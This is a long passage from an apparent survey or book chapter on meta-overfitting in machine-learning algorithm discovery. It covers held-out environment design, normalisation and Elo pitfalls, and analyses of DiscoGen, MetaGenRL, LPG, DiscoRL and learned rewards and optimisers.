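Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built part of this protocol into software. Their program, DiscoGen, generates tasks for algorithm discovery agents, which are systems, often based on language models, that write and test machine learning code. In their example task, the agent has to write a loss function and a network for a reinforcement learner with memory, starting from empty functions. The meta-training environments are Ant and Freeway,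 a simplified Atari game. The meta-test environments are Pusher, a simulated robot arm that pushes an object, and Craftax, an open-ended survival game. The task runs as follows:

1. DiscoGen creates the code and the written descriptions for Ant and Freeway only.
2. The agent edits the loss and network files. It can train learners in both environments and see their scores, within a fixed budget.
3. Once the search has ended, DiscoGen generates the code for Pusher and Craftax.
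4. It overwrites every file except the two the agent was supposed to write, then trains new learners in the test environments.

The agent can't read the test code during the search because the code doesn't exist yet. It also gains nothing at meta-test by tampering with fixed files such as the training loop or the environment wrappers, since DiscoGen replaces them.

But DiscoGen hides the test environments only from the agent. The researcher who writes the task configuration knows them, and can change the agent and search again after seeing the result. Whiteson and colleagues proposed a stricter version for competitions, in which a neutral third party keeps the whole distribution secret and designers receive only a fixed set of tuning environments. They doubted that anyone could keep the distribution secret long enough to compare algorithms over several years. A language model's training data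 may also include descriptions of the test environments. To reduce this risk, Goldie and colleagues plan a private benchmark with datasets they have not named publicly.

DiscoGen also lacks a meta-validation set. It assigns each environment to meta-training, meta-test or neither, and in the experiments the agent decided what to submit after seeing only meta-training scores. Goldie and colleagues report that many submissions failed because the agent had fitted its code to the meta-training datasets, for example by hard-coding their input sizes. A meta-validation environment with different input sizes would have revealed this before the test. They also remark, without giving figures, that the top scorers in meta-training generally transferred poorly, and they describe two discovered algorithms that transferred especially well, neither of which had the best meta-training score. A designer could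 reserve some of the unused environments for meta-validation.

Another experiment by Goldie and colleagues shows how a test set can become a training set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the discovery agent's prompt 30 times to raise the agent's meta-test scores. Those scores were still a fair test of each algorithm, because the agent had not seen the test environments while writing it, but not of the prompt. They therefore evaluated the finished prompts on separate tasks, some of them from four areas of machine learning that had not been used to tune the prompt.

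DiscoGen was developed partly in response to older benchmarks for research agents. The DiscoGen paper criticises MLE-Bench (75 Kaggle-style tasks) and MLGym-Bench (13 tasks) for testing algorithms on the same datasets the agent used to discover them. According to the paper, the agent develops an algorithm with feedback from a dataset, and the benchmark then scores the trained model on test examples from that dataset. Such a test can detect a model that has memorised its training examples, but not an algorithm that works only on that dataset.

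### Near and far test environments

DiscoGen's example task combines two different tests. Pusher comes from the same suite of simulated robots as Ant, so a split by suite would have put both in the same set. Craftax has little in common with either meta-training environment. If the discovered loss still beats the baseline on Pusher, the search probably did not fit Ant alone. If it also beats the baseline on Craftax, the loss may be useful for quite different problems. The agent also wrote the network, so neither result would show that the loss works with another network.

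The appropriate distance depends on the range stated in step 1. Whiteson and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning competition in which an agent had to keep a helicopter hovering in an unknown wind that changed from trial to trial. If the goal is to fly that helicopter in any weather, new winds are the right test, and failure in an Atari game would not be overfitting. Someone who claims to have found a general-purpose training rule needs to test it on much more than new winds.

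The designer should report near and far results separately. An advantage of 0.08 on near environments and −0.04 on far ones averages to 0.02, which suggests a small general improvement even though the objective hurts performance on far environments.

Using several test environments can also make a test seem more distant from discovery than it is. DiscoBench, a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks for comparing agents, uses the games Breakout and Freeway for discovery in its single-agent on-policy tasks, and Asterix and Space Invaders for testing. All four are simplified Atari games from one small suite. Another DiscoBench task is to detect speech from brain recordings, and its meta-training and meta-test recordings come from the same person listening to different chapters of Sherlock Holmes. Both are near tests, although the test datasets are new.

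If the environments come from a generator with adjustable parameters, the designer can gradually make the test environments less like the training ones. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011) varied such parameters to compare two learning methods and identified regions of the problem space that favoured each. A similar experiment on a discovered objective could lengthen the episodes or make rewards rarer until the objective's advantage over the baseline disappears, which would give a user more information than a single average.

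### What can look like meta-overfitting

Subtracting the baseline's score when calculating the meta-generalisation gap removes a difference in difficulty only if that difference lowers both scores by the same amount. Suppose the discovered objective scores 0.80 and the baseline 0.70 on meta-training, and both scores halve on the harder meta-test environments. The advantage falls from 0.10 to 0.05, which gives a gap of 0.05, although the discovered objective is still 14% better than the baseline. DiscoBench includes some differences of this kind by design. Goldie and colleagues reserved slow-to-run datasets for testing to save compute, and one DiscoBench domain uses small physics puzzles for discovery and larger ones for testing.

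A gap can also appear because the test environments leave little room for improvement. If the baseline reaches 0.98 on an environment where the maximum is 1, no objective can beat it by more than 0.02. An objective that beat the baseline by 0.10 on meta-training would then have a gap of at least 0.08, however well it generalises. The same happens if the task is so hard that neither learner makes progress. The designer can check for this before the search by running the baseline and a deliberately weakened copy of it in each proposed test environment. If their scores are the same, the environment probably can't reveal a moderate improvement either. Whiteson and colleagues suggested in 2009 that researchers should widen the class of environments once algorithms approach the highest possible scores.

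Normalisation causes a subtler problem, which Whiteson and colleagues illustrate with temperatures. Ignoring units, the average of −32 °C and 130 °F is 49, and the average of −10 °C and 100 °F is 45. After converting everything to Celsius, the second pair has the higher average. The ranking of objectives by average return can also depend on the scales used, since the scale of a reward function is often arbitrary. If a discovered objective leads by 100 raw points in each of two environments, and the designer divides by a range of 1,000 in the first and 2,000 in the second, the normalised leads are 0.10 and 0.05. The difference comes only from the chosen ranges. The designer should therefore fix the ranges in step 5 and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

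Counting the environments in which the discovered objective beats the baseline avoids the need for common units. Whiteson and colleagues recommend this when the environments are very different from each other, together with a sign test to check whether chance alone could explain the count. In their experiment, they pooled the variants of all three problems and found that the configuration with the highest average return was significantly worse, by this criterion, than one chosen through pairwise comparisons. But a count doesn't measure the size of each win. An objective that leads by 0.20 in every meta-training environment and by 0.01 in every meta-test environment wins in every environment of both sets, although it has lost almost all of its advantage.

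Elo ratings, which DiscoBench uses, have the same weakness. They convert wins and losses into points, where a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 91%, and this can make small changes in performance look large. If a discovered objective wins 90% of its comparisons with the baseline on meta-training and 60% on meta-test, its lead drops from about 382 points to 70. Yet its average returns may have changed very little if most comparisons were close.

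An Elo rating also depends on the other methods in the pool. Each comparison moves points from one method to the other, so one method's rating can rise only if others fall. A discovered objective can therefore lose rating points because a third method generalised better, even if its own advantage over the baseline stayed the same. Goldie and colleagues interpret a small rise in the baseline's rating between meta-training and meta-test as a sign of meta-overfitting. They may be right, but measuring the gap between meta-training and meta-test performance requires the returns.

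The winning objective's inflated search score would also widen the gap between meta-training and test performance, so the meta-training result should come from fresh seeds. A learning rate that suits only the meta-training environments can widen the gap too, and tuning the rate for each test environment may reduce it.

### When the task is already known

Some designers only need an objective that works in the setting where it was discovered. A company may want to train controllers for one machine in one simulator, with a fixed learner and training horizon. It doesn't need to hold out environments, because it won't use the objective in any others. It only needs to choose the objective with one set of seeds and evaluate it with another. Goldie and colleagues grant that testing on the discovery datasets can be valid in some settings, but add that this is not usually the aim of algorithm discovery.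 A Kaggle competition is arguably one of those settings, since the goal is the best model for a particular dataset.

Still, a single task often includes varied conditions. Whiteson and colleagues point out that if the target contained only one fully known environment, there would be nothing to learn, and a planning algorithm could calculate a policy directly. A real machine may carry different loads or wear out over time. If the company retrains its controller whenever this happens, the objective needs to work across those conditions, and the designer should hold some of them out for evaluation.

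### When only a few environments exist

Splitting by family uses up environments quickly. DiscoGen supports 13 environments for single-agent on-policy reinforcement learning, but they come from only three suites: seven simulated robots, four simplified Atari games and two versions of Craftax. DiscoGen can assign the 13 environments to meta-training, meta-test or neither in about 1.58 million ways, but only 12 of these give all the environments in a suite the same assignment. Adding a meta-validation set would leave one suite for each set, so the search would run on only one kind of problem.

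A generator can provide more environments. Whiteson and colleagues, for example, distorted three standard problems, but the resulting environments still belong to three families, so they improve the near test and not the far test. Another option is to skip meta-validation and fix the selection rule in advance, for instance by taking the best candidate of the last generation after retraining with fresh seeds. This keeps a family free for the meta-test but leads to a worse choice among the candidates.

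The designer can also rotate the held-out family, which means repeating the whole search once for each family and leaving a different one out each time. Every family then serves as a test for objectives whose discovery did not involve it. Let $A_f$ be the advantage over the tuned baseline on family $f$, measured with fresh seeds. The gap for that family is

$$\text{gap}_f = A_f(\text{search with } f) - A_f(\text{search without } f).$$

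Both terms refer to the same environments, so a harder test set or a different normalisation can't produce a gap by itself. If $f$ has no room for improvement, both terms will be close to zero. The designer then learns nothing from that family but doesn't mistake the result for overfitting.

A full rotation takes a lot of compute. If each of the five environments in Sygkounas and colleagues' search counted as a family, it would need five searches with four environments each, or at least 24,000 training runs before any testing. At the speed of their search, and if all environments take equally long, this would occupy four A100 GPUs for around 50 days. It would yield only five test results, and these would not be independent, because any two searches would share three of their four environments. A designer without that much compute could hold out only two or three families in turn and report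 which ones were never held out.

Rotation evaluates the search procedure, and each search may produce a different objective. The designer can then use the objective from a final search on all families, which will probably be at least as good because that search covered more kinds of problem. The rotation results indicate how well objectives from this procedure tend to transfer, but the final objective has no held-out test. If the designer changes the search after looking at those results, every family has influenced the design, and a clean meta-test would require a new family.

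## Experiments on unseen environments

Since 2018, several groups have discovered training rules on one set of tasks and tested them on another. The rules usually kept some of their advantage on the new tasks, but in a few cases it disappeared or reversed. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the test tasks had already influenced the search, and on what else changed along with the tasks.

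### Longer searches

An early example of meta-overfitting comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) searched for an update rule that trains a neural network on data without labels. A good rule should turn raw inputs into features that a simple classifier can use to learn a new task. To score a rule, they fitted a linear model to the features of a few labelled examples and tested it on other examples.

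Metz and colleagues meta-trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet collections and small images of characters in various fonts. The inner learners were fully connected networks with two to five layers. The test data were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, ImageNet classes left out of the search, and film reviews, which the network had to help sort into two classes. The reviews were far from the meta-training data because the search had used only images.

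The search ran for about eight days on 512 workers. After 200 hours, the rule was still improving on the meta-training data and on unseen image datasets, but it did poorly on the film reviews. It had done better on them 30 hours into the search, when it outperformed a randomly initialised network by almost 10%.

If the rules had been tested only on images, a longer search would have looked better throughout. The stated goal was a general-purpose rule, so the result on text counts as both meta-overfitting and a meta-level Goodhart effect. But the evidence comes from one search and one text dataset, and the ten repeated runs on the reviews only show how much results vary under a fixed rule. Even the 30-hour rule was weak in absolute terms, and it was compared with an untrained network, not with a good hand-designed method for text. Other researchers therefore can't use this experiment to decide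 when to stop their own searches.

More search can make an objective worse even in the environment used to discover it. In MetaGenRL, the agents learn while the search is still adjusting their shared objective. On LunarLander, a task in which the agent lands a spacecraft, the agents became good early in the search, so later adjustments relied mostly on agents that had little left to learn. These adjustments made the objective worse at training a new agent from scratch on the same task, which MetaGenRL's designers found by training fresh agents at several points in the search. They suspect that the objective "forgets" the early stages of training. A test on new environments alone could easily make this look like a failure of transfer, even though the problem occurs without any change of environment.

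### Leaving out one environment at a time

The experiments in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* come close to the rotation of held-out families described in the previous section. The three main environments were LunarLander and two simulated robots from MuJoCo, HalfCheetah and Hopper. MetaGenRL's designers discovered objectives on different subsets of the three and used each objective to train new agents in all of them. Each search used 20 agents with 600,000 environment steps each, and the new agents trained for one million steps. The designers ran every search with six seeds and tested each resulting objective with two more, so each MetaGenRL score is a mean over 12 agents. The table shows mean returns, with unseen environments in bold:

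| Discovery environments | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Hopper | 2185 | 2433 | **18** |
| HalfCheetah, LunarLander | 2551 | **2363** | 258 |
| Hopper, LunarLander | **4160** | 2966 | 146 |
| Hopper | **3646** | 2937 | **−62** |
| LunarLander | **4366** | **2717** | 244 |
| PPO (hand-designed) | 1455 | 1894 | 187 |
| DDPG (hand-designed) | 8315 | 2718 | 288 |

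Including Hopper in the search made little difference to scores on Hopper. The objective discovered on HalfCheetah and LunarLander scored 2363, compared with 2433 for the one discovered on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and both beat PPO. On LunarLander, objectives scored much higher if the search had included that environment. Those discovered with it scored between 146 and 258, while those discovered without it scored 18 and −62, well below PPO.

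On HalfCheetah, all three objectives discovered without it scored higher than the two discovered with it, which is the opposite of meta-overfitting. With so few environments, the conclusion depends heavily on which one the researchers hold out. The main plot of generalisation uses Hopper, where transfer worked. The method would have looked much less general if the plot had used LunarLander.

The table also shows that the objective MetaGenRL discovered on LunarLander alone trained both MuJoCo robots better than PPO did. LunarLander is not a MuJoCo task, so Oh and colleagues' description of MetaGenRL as transfer between MuJoCo tasks was too narrow.

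Some of the LunarLander agents got stuck early, which lowered the means and increased the variance. The designers also show the results without the four worst of the 12 runs. Excluding those runs helps diagnose the problem but doesn't estimate the performance a user would get, since the user can't know in advance which runs to discard.

The MetaGenRL paper compared its method with RL², which received up to 100 million steps for discovery, more than eight times as many as MetaGenRL. After discovery on HalfCheetah and LunarLander, RL² scored 283 on LunarLander, almost as much as DDPG, but only 5 on unseen Hopper. The paper concluded that RL² had overfitted completely to its discovery environments.

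The Hopper result alone is weak evidence for this, because RL² scored only 289 there even when the discovery set included Hopper. LunarLander provides a better comparison. When it was left out of the discovery set, RL²'s score fell from 283 to −479, while MetaGenRL's fell from 258 to 18. The input format may be part of the reason. The environments have different numbers of observations and actions, so the designers padded both with zeros for RL², and a network that has learned what each input means on two robots can't apply that knowledge to a spacecraft.

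A third method, Evolved Policy Gradients (EPG), did badly everywhere. It scored −707 on LunarLander with that environment in the discovery set and −540 without it. These scores are not evidence about transfer, because EPG did not find an objective that worked on LunarLander even when the discovery set included it.

### From toy tasks to Atari

LPG's discovery environments had far less in common with its test environments. In 2020, Oh and colleagues discovered the LPG rule on 15 toy tasks: five grid worlds with objects in fixed places, five with objects in random places, and five chains in which the first action determines the reward at the end. They then used the rule to train agents on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. The agents ended training above human level in 14 games.

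On the Atari games, LPG performed worse overall than A2C, the standard hand-designed algorithm it had beaten on most of the toy tasks. It still won in a few games, such as Tutankham, but in Yars' Revenge its agents settled on a poor policy too early. The inner learner also changed between discovery and test. Most of the toy tasks used agents that stored a separate entry for every state in a table, whereas the Atari agents were convolutional networks with several layers. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the lost advantage was due to the games and how much to the learner.

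The test games were also not completely held out. Oh and colleagues chose the update rule and its hyperparameters based on scores on Breakout and Boxing, then reported results on all 57 games, including those two. The direct effect is small, since these games could account for at most two of the 14 successes. A more important limitation is that the meta-validation games came from the same family as the test games, so Atari scores helped determine which version of the rule was tested, even though the rule was trained on toy tasks.

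They also added a hand-designed term to the rule after finding that it slightly improved performance on Atari. The term subtracts an estimate that depends on the state but not on the action, a common way to make updates less noisy. The 14 successes therefore came from a discovered rule with a small manual correction for the test family. They are still strong evidence that a rule discovered on very simple tasks can be useful in complex ones, but weaker evidence for how the unmodified rule would do on a family its designers had never tried.

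### More discovery environments

Oh and colleagues also ran the discovery process with fewer toy tasks and counted the Atari games in which the resulting agents exceeded human level. The count rose quickly with the number of tasks. They suggested that a larger set of environments might be enough to find a general-purpose rule.

However, the curve does not isolate the effect of the number of tasks. Oh and colleagues report that some kinds of task, such as the delayed-reward chains, improved transfer significantly. A larger set may therefore do better because it contains a new kind of problem, and ten more grid worlds might have added little. Counting games above human level also misses improvements that don't cross that threshold. The plot includes lines for well-known hand-designed algorithms, but Oh and colleagues caution that these are only a rough guide because the algorithms used different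 networks and preprocessing.

MetaGenRL did not clearly benefit from training on more environments. Its designers added two simulated robots, Walker and Ant, and doubled the number of agents to 40. An objective trained on HalfCheetah, LunarLander, Walker and Ant scored 2452 on unseen Hopper, compared with 2363 without Walker and Ant. Adding Walker and Ant to HalfCheetah and Hopper lowered the score on unseen LunarLander from 18 to −148. The designers suggest that the objective may struggle to tell environments apart because it doesn't receive their observations, and that the hyperparameters may have needed retuning for the larger set.

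The new environments may have been too similar to the old ones. Walker and Ant are robots that have to learn to move, like HalfCheetah and Hopper, whereas LPG's chains posed a problem that the grid worlds did not. If the new environments were too similar, the two results are compatible, and the variety of the environments matters more than their number. Neither group tested this directly. A direct test would compare searches that use the same number of environments but draw them from different numbers of families.

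Jackson, Jiang and colleagues traced part of LPG's generalisation gap to the choice of meta-training environments. They made the selection of these environments part of the search, using unsupervised environment design, a family of methods that select or generate training environments according to how learners perform in them. Goldie and colleagues describe this approach as complementary to their own comparison of search methods, which varied how the search proposed a rule.

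### Which DiscoRL results are held out

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, applied the approach on a much larger scale. Its rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network that defines the loss for an agent's policy and predictions. Some of these predictions have no preset meaning, so the search can determine what the agent should predict. During discovery, a large population of agents shared the rule, and each agent trained in its own environment.

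The article has two main versions. Disco57 came from the 57 Atari games, and Disco103 from a larger set that also included ProcGen, a suite of procedurally generated games, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world. Whether a result is held out therefore depends on the version:

| Test benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Used for discovery | Used for discovery |
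| ProcGen | Unseen | Used for discovery |
| DMLab-30 | Unseen | Used for discovery |
| Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban | Unseen | Unseen |

Atari is the best known of these benchmarks, but an Atari score only measures how well DiscoRL does on the games used to discover it. The evidence for generalisation comes from Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and from both versions of DiscoRL on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL performs well in unseen environments, including some with radically different observations and actions. These environments cover a much wider range than those used to test MetaGenRL.

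The ProcGen and DMLab-30 tests are called "zero-shot" because the discovered rule stays fixed, but the agents still have to learn each new game from scratch.

The Atari results of LPG and DiscoRL measure different things because their splits differ. Almost all of the 14 games on which LPG reached human level were held out, whereas DiscoRL's search used all 57 of its games. A higher Atari score for DiscoRL could therefore reflect a better general rule, a better fit to Atari, or both. A fair comparison of how well the two rules generalise would have to use benchmarks that neither search included.

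Comparing the two versions of DiscoRL on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban is better than testing each version on its own set, because the tests stay the same while the discovery set grows. Oh and colleagues report that performance improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the discovery environments, and with the amount of experience. Moving from Disco57 to Disco103 changes at least the first three of these at once. Another search using 103 Atari games could separate them, if there were enough suitable games.

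Adding environments to discovery also leaves fewer for held-out testing. ProcGen and DMLab-30 could reveal meta-overfitting in Disco57, but not in Disco103, because they were used to discover it. Oh and colleagues released the discovery code and the trained weights of Disco103, so researchers who use these weights need environments outside all three discovery benchmarks for a clean test. The article also covers agents with many more parameters than those used in discovery, but this changes the learner as well as the environment.

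### Objectives that stay close to a hand-designed one

In their 2025 comparison of search methods, Goldie and colleagues discovered learned losses and optimisers either on a single simulated robot, Ant, or on four simplified Atari games. They tested the results on the same ten environments: Ant, three other simulated robots, the four games, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, and an early version of Craftax. Nine of the ten were therefore unseen when discovery used Ant, and six when it used the games.

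With LPO, the losses that did best in unseen environments came from a language model, o3-mini, which started from PPO's formula and wrote new versions as code. On the discovery environments, these losses did significantly worse than those from every other method, so choosing the method with the highest discovery score would have meant rejecting the one that transferred best.

It is less clear that the losses transferred better because a language model proposed them. Goldie and colleagues find the result unsurprising, since the proposed losses are very similar to PPO and PPO works in many kinds of environment. Researchers had used PPO on simulated robots and Atari games for years, so the search started from a formula that had already been used in the "unseen" environments. Only a comparison with unmodified PPO would show whether the search added anything. The evolved network also started near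 PPO, so the language model's losses probably transferred better because they stayed closer to it. Similarly, the 30-hour rule of Metz and colleagues was less specialised because less search went into it.

The same pattern appeared with OPEN, a learned optimiser that turns gradients into changes to an agent's weights. Its recurrent version has a memory that lasts for the agent's whole training. Goldie and colleagues found that a recurrent OPEN network, discovered in an earlier search on the four games, performed well on those games but had overfitted to them. The language model's best proposal was very similar to Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser, and did better in unseen environments, though it also benefited from a learning rate tuned for each environment.

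A low discovery score does not generally predict good transfer. For a simpler optimiser that received only weights, gradients and running averages, the language model did best both on the discovery environments and elsewhere. For a version of OPEN without memory, its proposals failed badly. Many produced errors, and the model could not make good use of the additional inputs.

Goldie and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate a discovered one on artificial inputs, without further environment steps. For LPO and the memoryless OPEN, both discovered on the games, a copy of the same size did slightly better than the original in unseen environments, and may have done so because it lost some of the original's accidental fit. Copies of LPG, which was discovered in grid worlds and tested on the simplified Atari games, also had higher average scores than the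 original, but the confidence interval for the same-size copy overlapped the original's. Each result also comes from a single search.

Goldie and colleagues left two of the worst failures to transfer out of their plots. They had converted two optimisers from the games into mathematical formulas, which produced invalid numbers in unseen environments. They disclose the omission, but a reader who compares only the plotted scores would miss these failures. It would be better to count such runs as failures in the average, for instance by giving them the score of an untrained agent.

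### DiscoBench ratings

On DiscoBench, Goldie and colleagues ran the same agent program with three open models, three times per task, and rated the results against each other and a hand-designed baseline. In most tasks, the agent had to write one component, such as a loss, and in the others it had to write all of them. The overall Elo ratings, with 95% intervals, were:

| | Meta-training | Meta-test | Change |
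|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1129 (1109–1150) | 1144 (1120–1166) | +15 |
| Deepseek-v3.2 | 1031 (1013–1049) | 998 (974–1016) | −33 |
| Devstral2 | 948 (928–969) | 928 (909–951) | −20 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 (871–914) | 931 (911–955) | +39 |

The baseline's rise is only weak evidence of the meta-overfitting that Goldie and colleagues infer from it. The baseline's two intervals overlap almost completely, and GPT-OSS rose by more than twice as much. The baseline's lead grew over Deepseek-v3.2 and Devstral2 but shrank over GPT-OSS. Its expected win rate rose from about 64% to 70% against Deepseek-v3.2 and fell from about 80% to 77% against GPT-OSS. Two of the three models may have produced algorithms that overfitted the discovery data, but this was not a general pattern among the agents.

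On the harder tasks, where agents had to write every component, the baseline's rating instead fell from 1443 to 1388, while Devstral2's rose from 790 to 1010. The baseline's overall rise therefore came from tasks with a single component. The changes on the harder tasks don't prove that the agents' algorithms generalised well, because there is only one of them for each area of machine learning and the intervals are wide.

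Failed runs make the ratings even harder to interpret. Deepseek-v3.2 produced a working solution in 65.7% of attempts, and the other two models in about 52%. In comparisons between agents, a model with more successful runs beats one with fewer, so the ratings partly measure how reliably the agent writes working code. Comparisons with the baseline do not penalise failed runs. So if an algorithm crashes on the test data because the agent hard-coded the size of the discovery data, the baseline presumably gains no additional points, even though this is an extreme case of overfitting. A better measure would report separately how often solutions that worked in discovery failed at meta-test, and how much the remaining solutions' performance changed relative to the baseline.

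The ranking of algorithms also varied between datasets within a single task, so a change in rating may depend on which datasets DiscoBench assigns to each side of the split. Because the split is fixed, the results can't show whether the ratings would change in the same direction if the datasets switched sides.

### Tuning the search on more tasks

In the prompt-tuning experiment from the previous section, Goldie and colleagues used 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks to guide the 30 rewrites, so more tasks meant fewer rewrites per task. The table shows how the final prompts did on DiscoBench, separately for the areas of machine learning that the tuning covered and those it left out.

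| Tasks used for tuning | Covered areas, meta-training | Covered areas, meta-test | Left-out areas, meta-training | Left-out areas, meta-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1031 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1005 | 1024 |

The ratings in both meta-test columns rise with every increase in the number of tasks. If the number of tasks had no effect, four ratings would fall in this order by chance about 4% of the time. Both columns evaluate the same four prompts, so they do not independently confirm each other.

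In the covered areas, most of the improvement comes from increasing the number of tasks from 10 to 30. The intervals for 1, 5 and 10 tasks overlap, while the one for 30 tasks (1042 to 1093) lies above all of them. In the areas left out of tuning, all four intervals overlap. The 30-task prompt leads the one-task prompt by 41 points in these areas, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 56%. This suggests that tuning on varied tasks helps even in new areas, but the effect may be small.

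A researcher who looked only at meta-training scores would have chosen a different prompt and missed the benefit of varied tuning tasks. In the covered areas, the five-task prompt scored highest at meta-training, though its 16-point lead over the 30-task prompt is within the uncertainty. At meta-test, it was 89 points behind the 30-task prompt and would be expected to win only about 37% of comparisons with it. In the areas left out, the ten-task prompt scored highest at meta-training but second-highest at meta-test.

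The intervals come from resampling the comparisons, so they do not measure how much the prompts would vary if the tuning were repeated. However, Goldie and colleagues noticed that prompts tuned on few tasks focused on details of those tasks, while prompts tuned on more tasks contained broader advice about machine learning, which makes it more plausible that the trend is real. Repeating the tuning several times for each number of tasks would be the most direct check.

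### Comparing the designs

Each design separates a different influence on transfer from the rest:

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues: one search tested at several times | When additional search starts to hurt on a kind of data | Whether another search would turn at the same point |
| MetaGenRL: each environment inside and outside the discovery set | How much discovery on an environment helps on that environment | Whether the result holds beyond three environments |
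| LPG: toy tasks, then Atari | Whether a rule can transfer very far | Whether a loss of advantage comes from the games or the learner |
| DiscoRL: two discovery sets, same unseen benchmarks | Whether a broader search transfers better | Whether number, diversity or complexity is responsible |
| Goldie and colleagues: several search methods, same test environments | Whether the best method on discovery tasks is also best elsewhere | How much credit belongs to the starting formula |
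| DiscoBench: agents and a baseline ranked on both sides | Whether their order changes | How much performance changes |

Of the designs in the table, only MetaGenRL's is known to have repeated the whole search with several seeds and tested every result. Its results are therefore evidence about the search procedure, not just about one rule that may have been unusually good or bad. However, it covers only a few environments. LPG was tested on many more, but its 57 test games all belong to one family.

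MetaGenRL's table also lets us calculate the gap from the previous section without changing the test environment, because the same baseline score cancels. Averaging the two-environment searches gives a gap of 184 on LunarLander, about 337 on Hopper and −1,792 on HalfCheetah. The units differ, but the signs are comparable, and HalfCheetah's is the opposite of the other two.

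## Experiments on unseen learners

LPG's move from toy tasks to Atari changed both the environments and the learner. Testing whether an objective depends on its learner requires changing only the learner.

### How an objective comes to fit its learner

A search that uses a single learner can't tell a good objective from one that merely corrects a weakness of that learner. The weakness may be as simple as a badly chosen step size. If a loss $L$ is multiplied by a constant $c$, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the weights by

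$$\Delta w = -\alpha c\,\nabla L,$$

so only the product $\alpha c$ matters. Suppose the search keeps $\alpha$ at a value that is too small. A candidate loss with a larger overall scale then trains agents faster and wins, although the old loss with a higher learning rate would do just as well. The optimiser Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which almost cancels the factor $c$. The winning loss would therefore lose its advantage as soon as someone used it with Adam.

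Learned optimisers can fit the width of a network in a similar way. A unit with $n$ inputs computes $z = \sum_i w_i x_i$. If an optimiser moves every weight by a fixed amount $h$ in the direction that increases $z$, then

$$\Delta z = h\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i| \approx h\,n\,m,$$

where $m$ is the average size of an input. Going from 512 to 4,096 inputs makes the change in $z$ eight times as large. A search that only ever trains networks of width 512 can find an $h$ that is ideal there and far too large for the wider network. Dividing $h$ by $n$ would prevent this, but the search has no reason to discover that division if $n$ never varies.

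A reward can also fit the way a particular algorithm explores. Many policy-gradient algorithms add a small bonus for random action choices to the return. Multiplying every reward by 100 does not change the best policy, but it makes the bonus 100 times weaker relative to the rewards, unless the algorithm rescales them. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, is unaffected if it stores its estimates in a table that starts at zero, because every estimate becomes 100 times larger and the same action keeps the highest estimate.

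### The grid

A test for these effects trains every objective with every learner in the same environments and for the same horizon. The rows of the resulting table are objectives and the columns are learners. In this invented example, the search discovered objective A with the small network:

| | Small network | Large network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Objective B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
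| A minus B | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

The averages are almost equal, but A leads B by 0.08 with the small network and trails it by 0.10 with the large one. The interaction between objective and learner is the difference between A's two leads, 0.08 − (−0.10) = 0.18. It would be zero if the effects of objective and learner were additive. When B is a tuned baseline, the interaction is the meta-generalisation gap with learners in place of environments.

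An interaction can occur without a change in rank. If A had scored 0.72 with the large network, the interaction would be 0.06, and A would still lead with both networks.

Two rows are also too few to show which objective is specialised. Objective A lost 0.20 on the large network, but this network may be harder to train, so that almost any objective would lose as much. In that case, B is the unusual one because it happens to suit large networks. Testing a third and fourth objective, preferably hand-designed ones with a long record of use, would show how large a drop is normal.

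Estimating an interaction as precisely as a lead within one column takes twice as many training runs per cell. If single runs vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ and each cell contains $s$ independent runs, the standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/s}$ for the lead and $2\sigma/\sqrt{s}$ for the interaction. With $\sigma = 0.10$ and 16 runs per cell, these are 0.035 and 0.05. An interaction of 0.06 would then be only 1.2 standard errors from zero and could easily be noise.

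The column for the original learner should come from fresh runs, because the search score is inflated. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write reward functions together with the code that determines what the agent observes. For a simulated robot arm that has to follow a moving target, the best of 30 candidates reached a success rate of 67% over three seeds. Retraining the same learner for the same number of steps with ten new seeds gave 45%. Someone who had tested only a different learner and got 45% could easily have blamed the new learner for the 22-point drop.

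### Rewards across discount factors and learning rates

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, ran such a grid with thousands of rows. They define a learning context as an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment without its reward. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to some contexts if another reward $r_2$ does worse there but better over the wider distribution of contexts. This is stricter than the definition of meta-overfitting used so far, because $r_2$ must overtake $r_1$ over the wider distribution, not just narrow its lead.

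Booth and colleagues used a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst grid with episodes of 200 steps. They measured performance as the total number of steps during training on which the agent was not hungry, so both fast learning and good final behaviour raised the score. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions.

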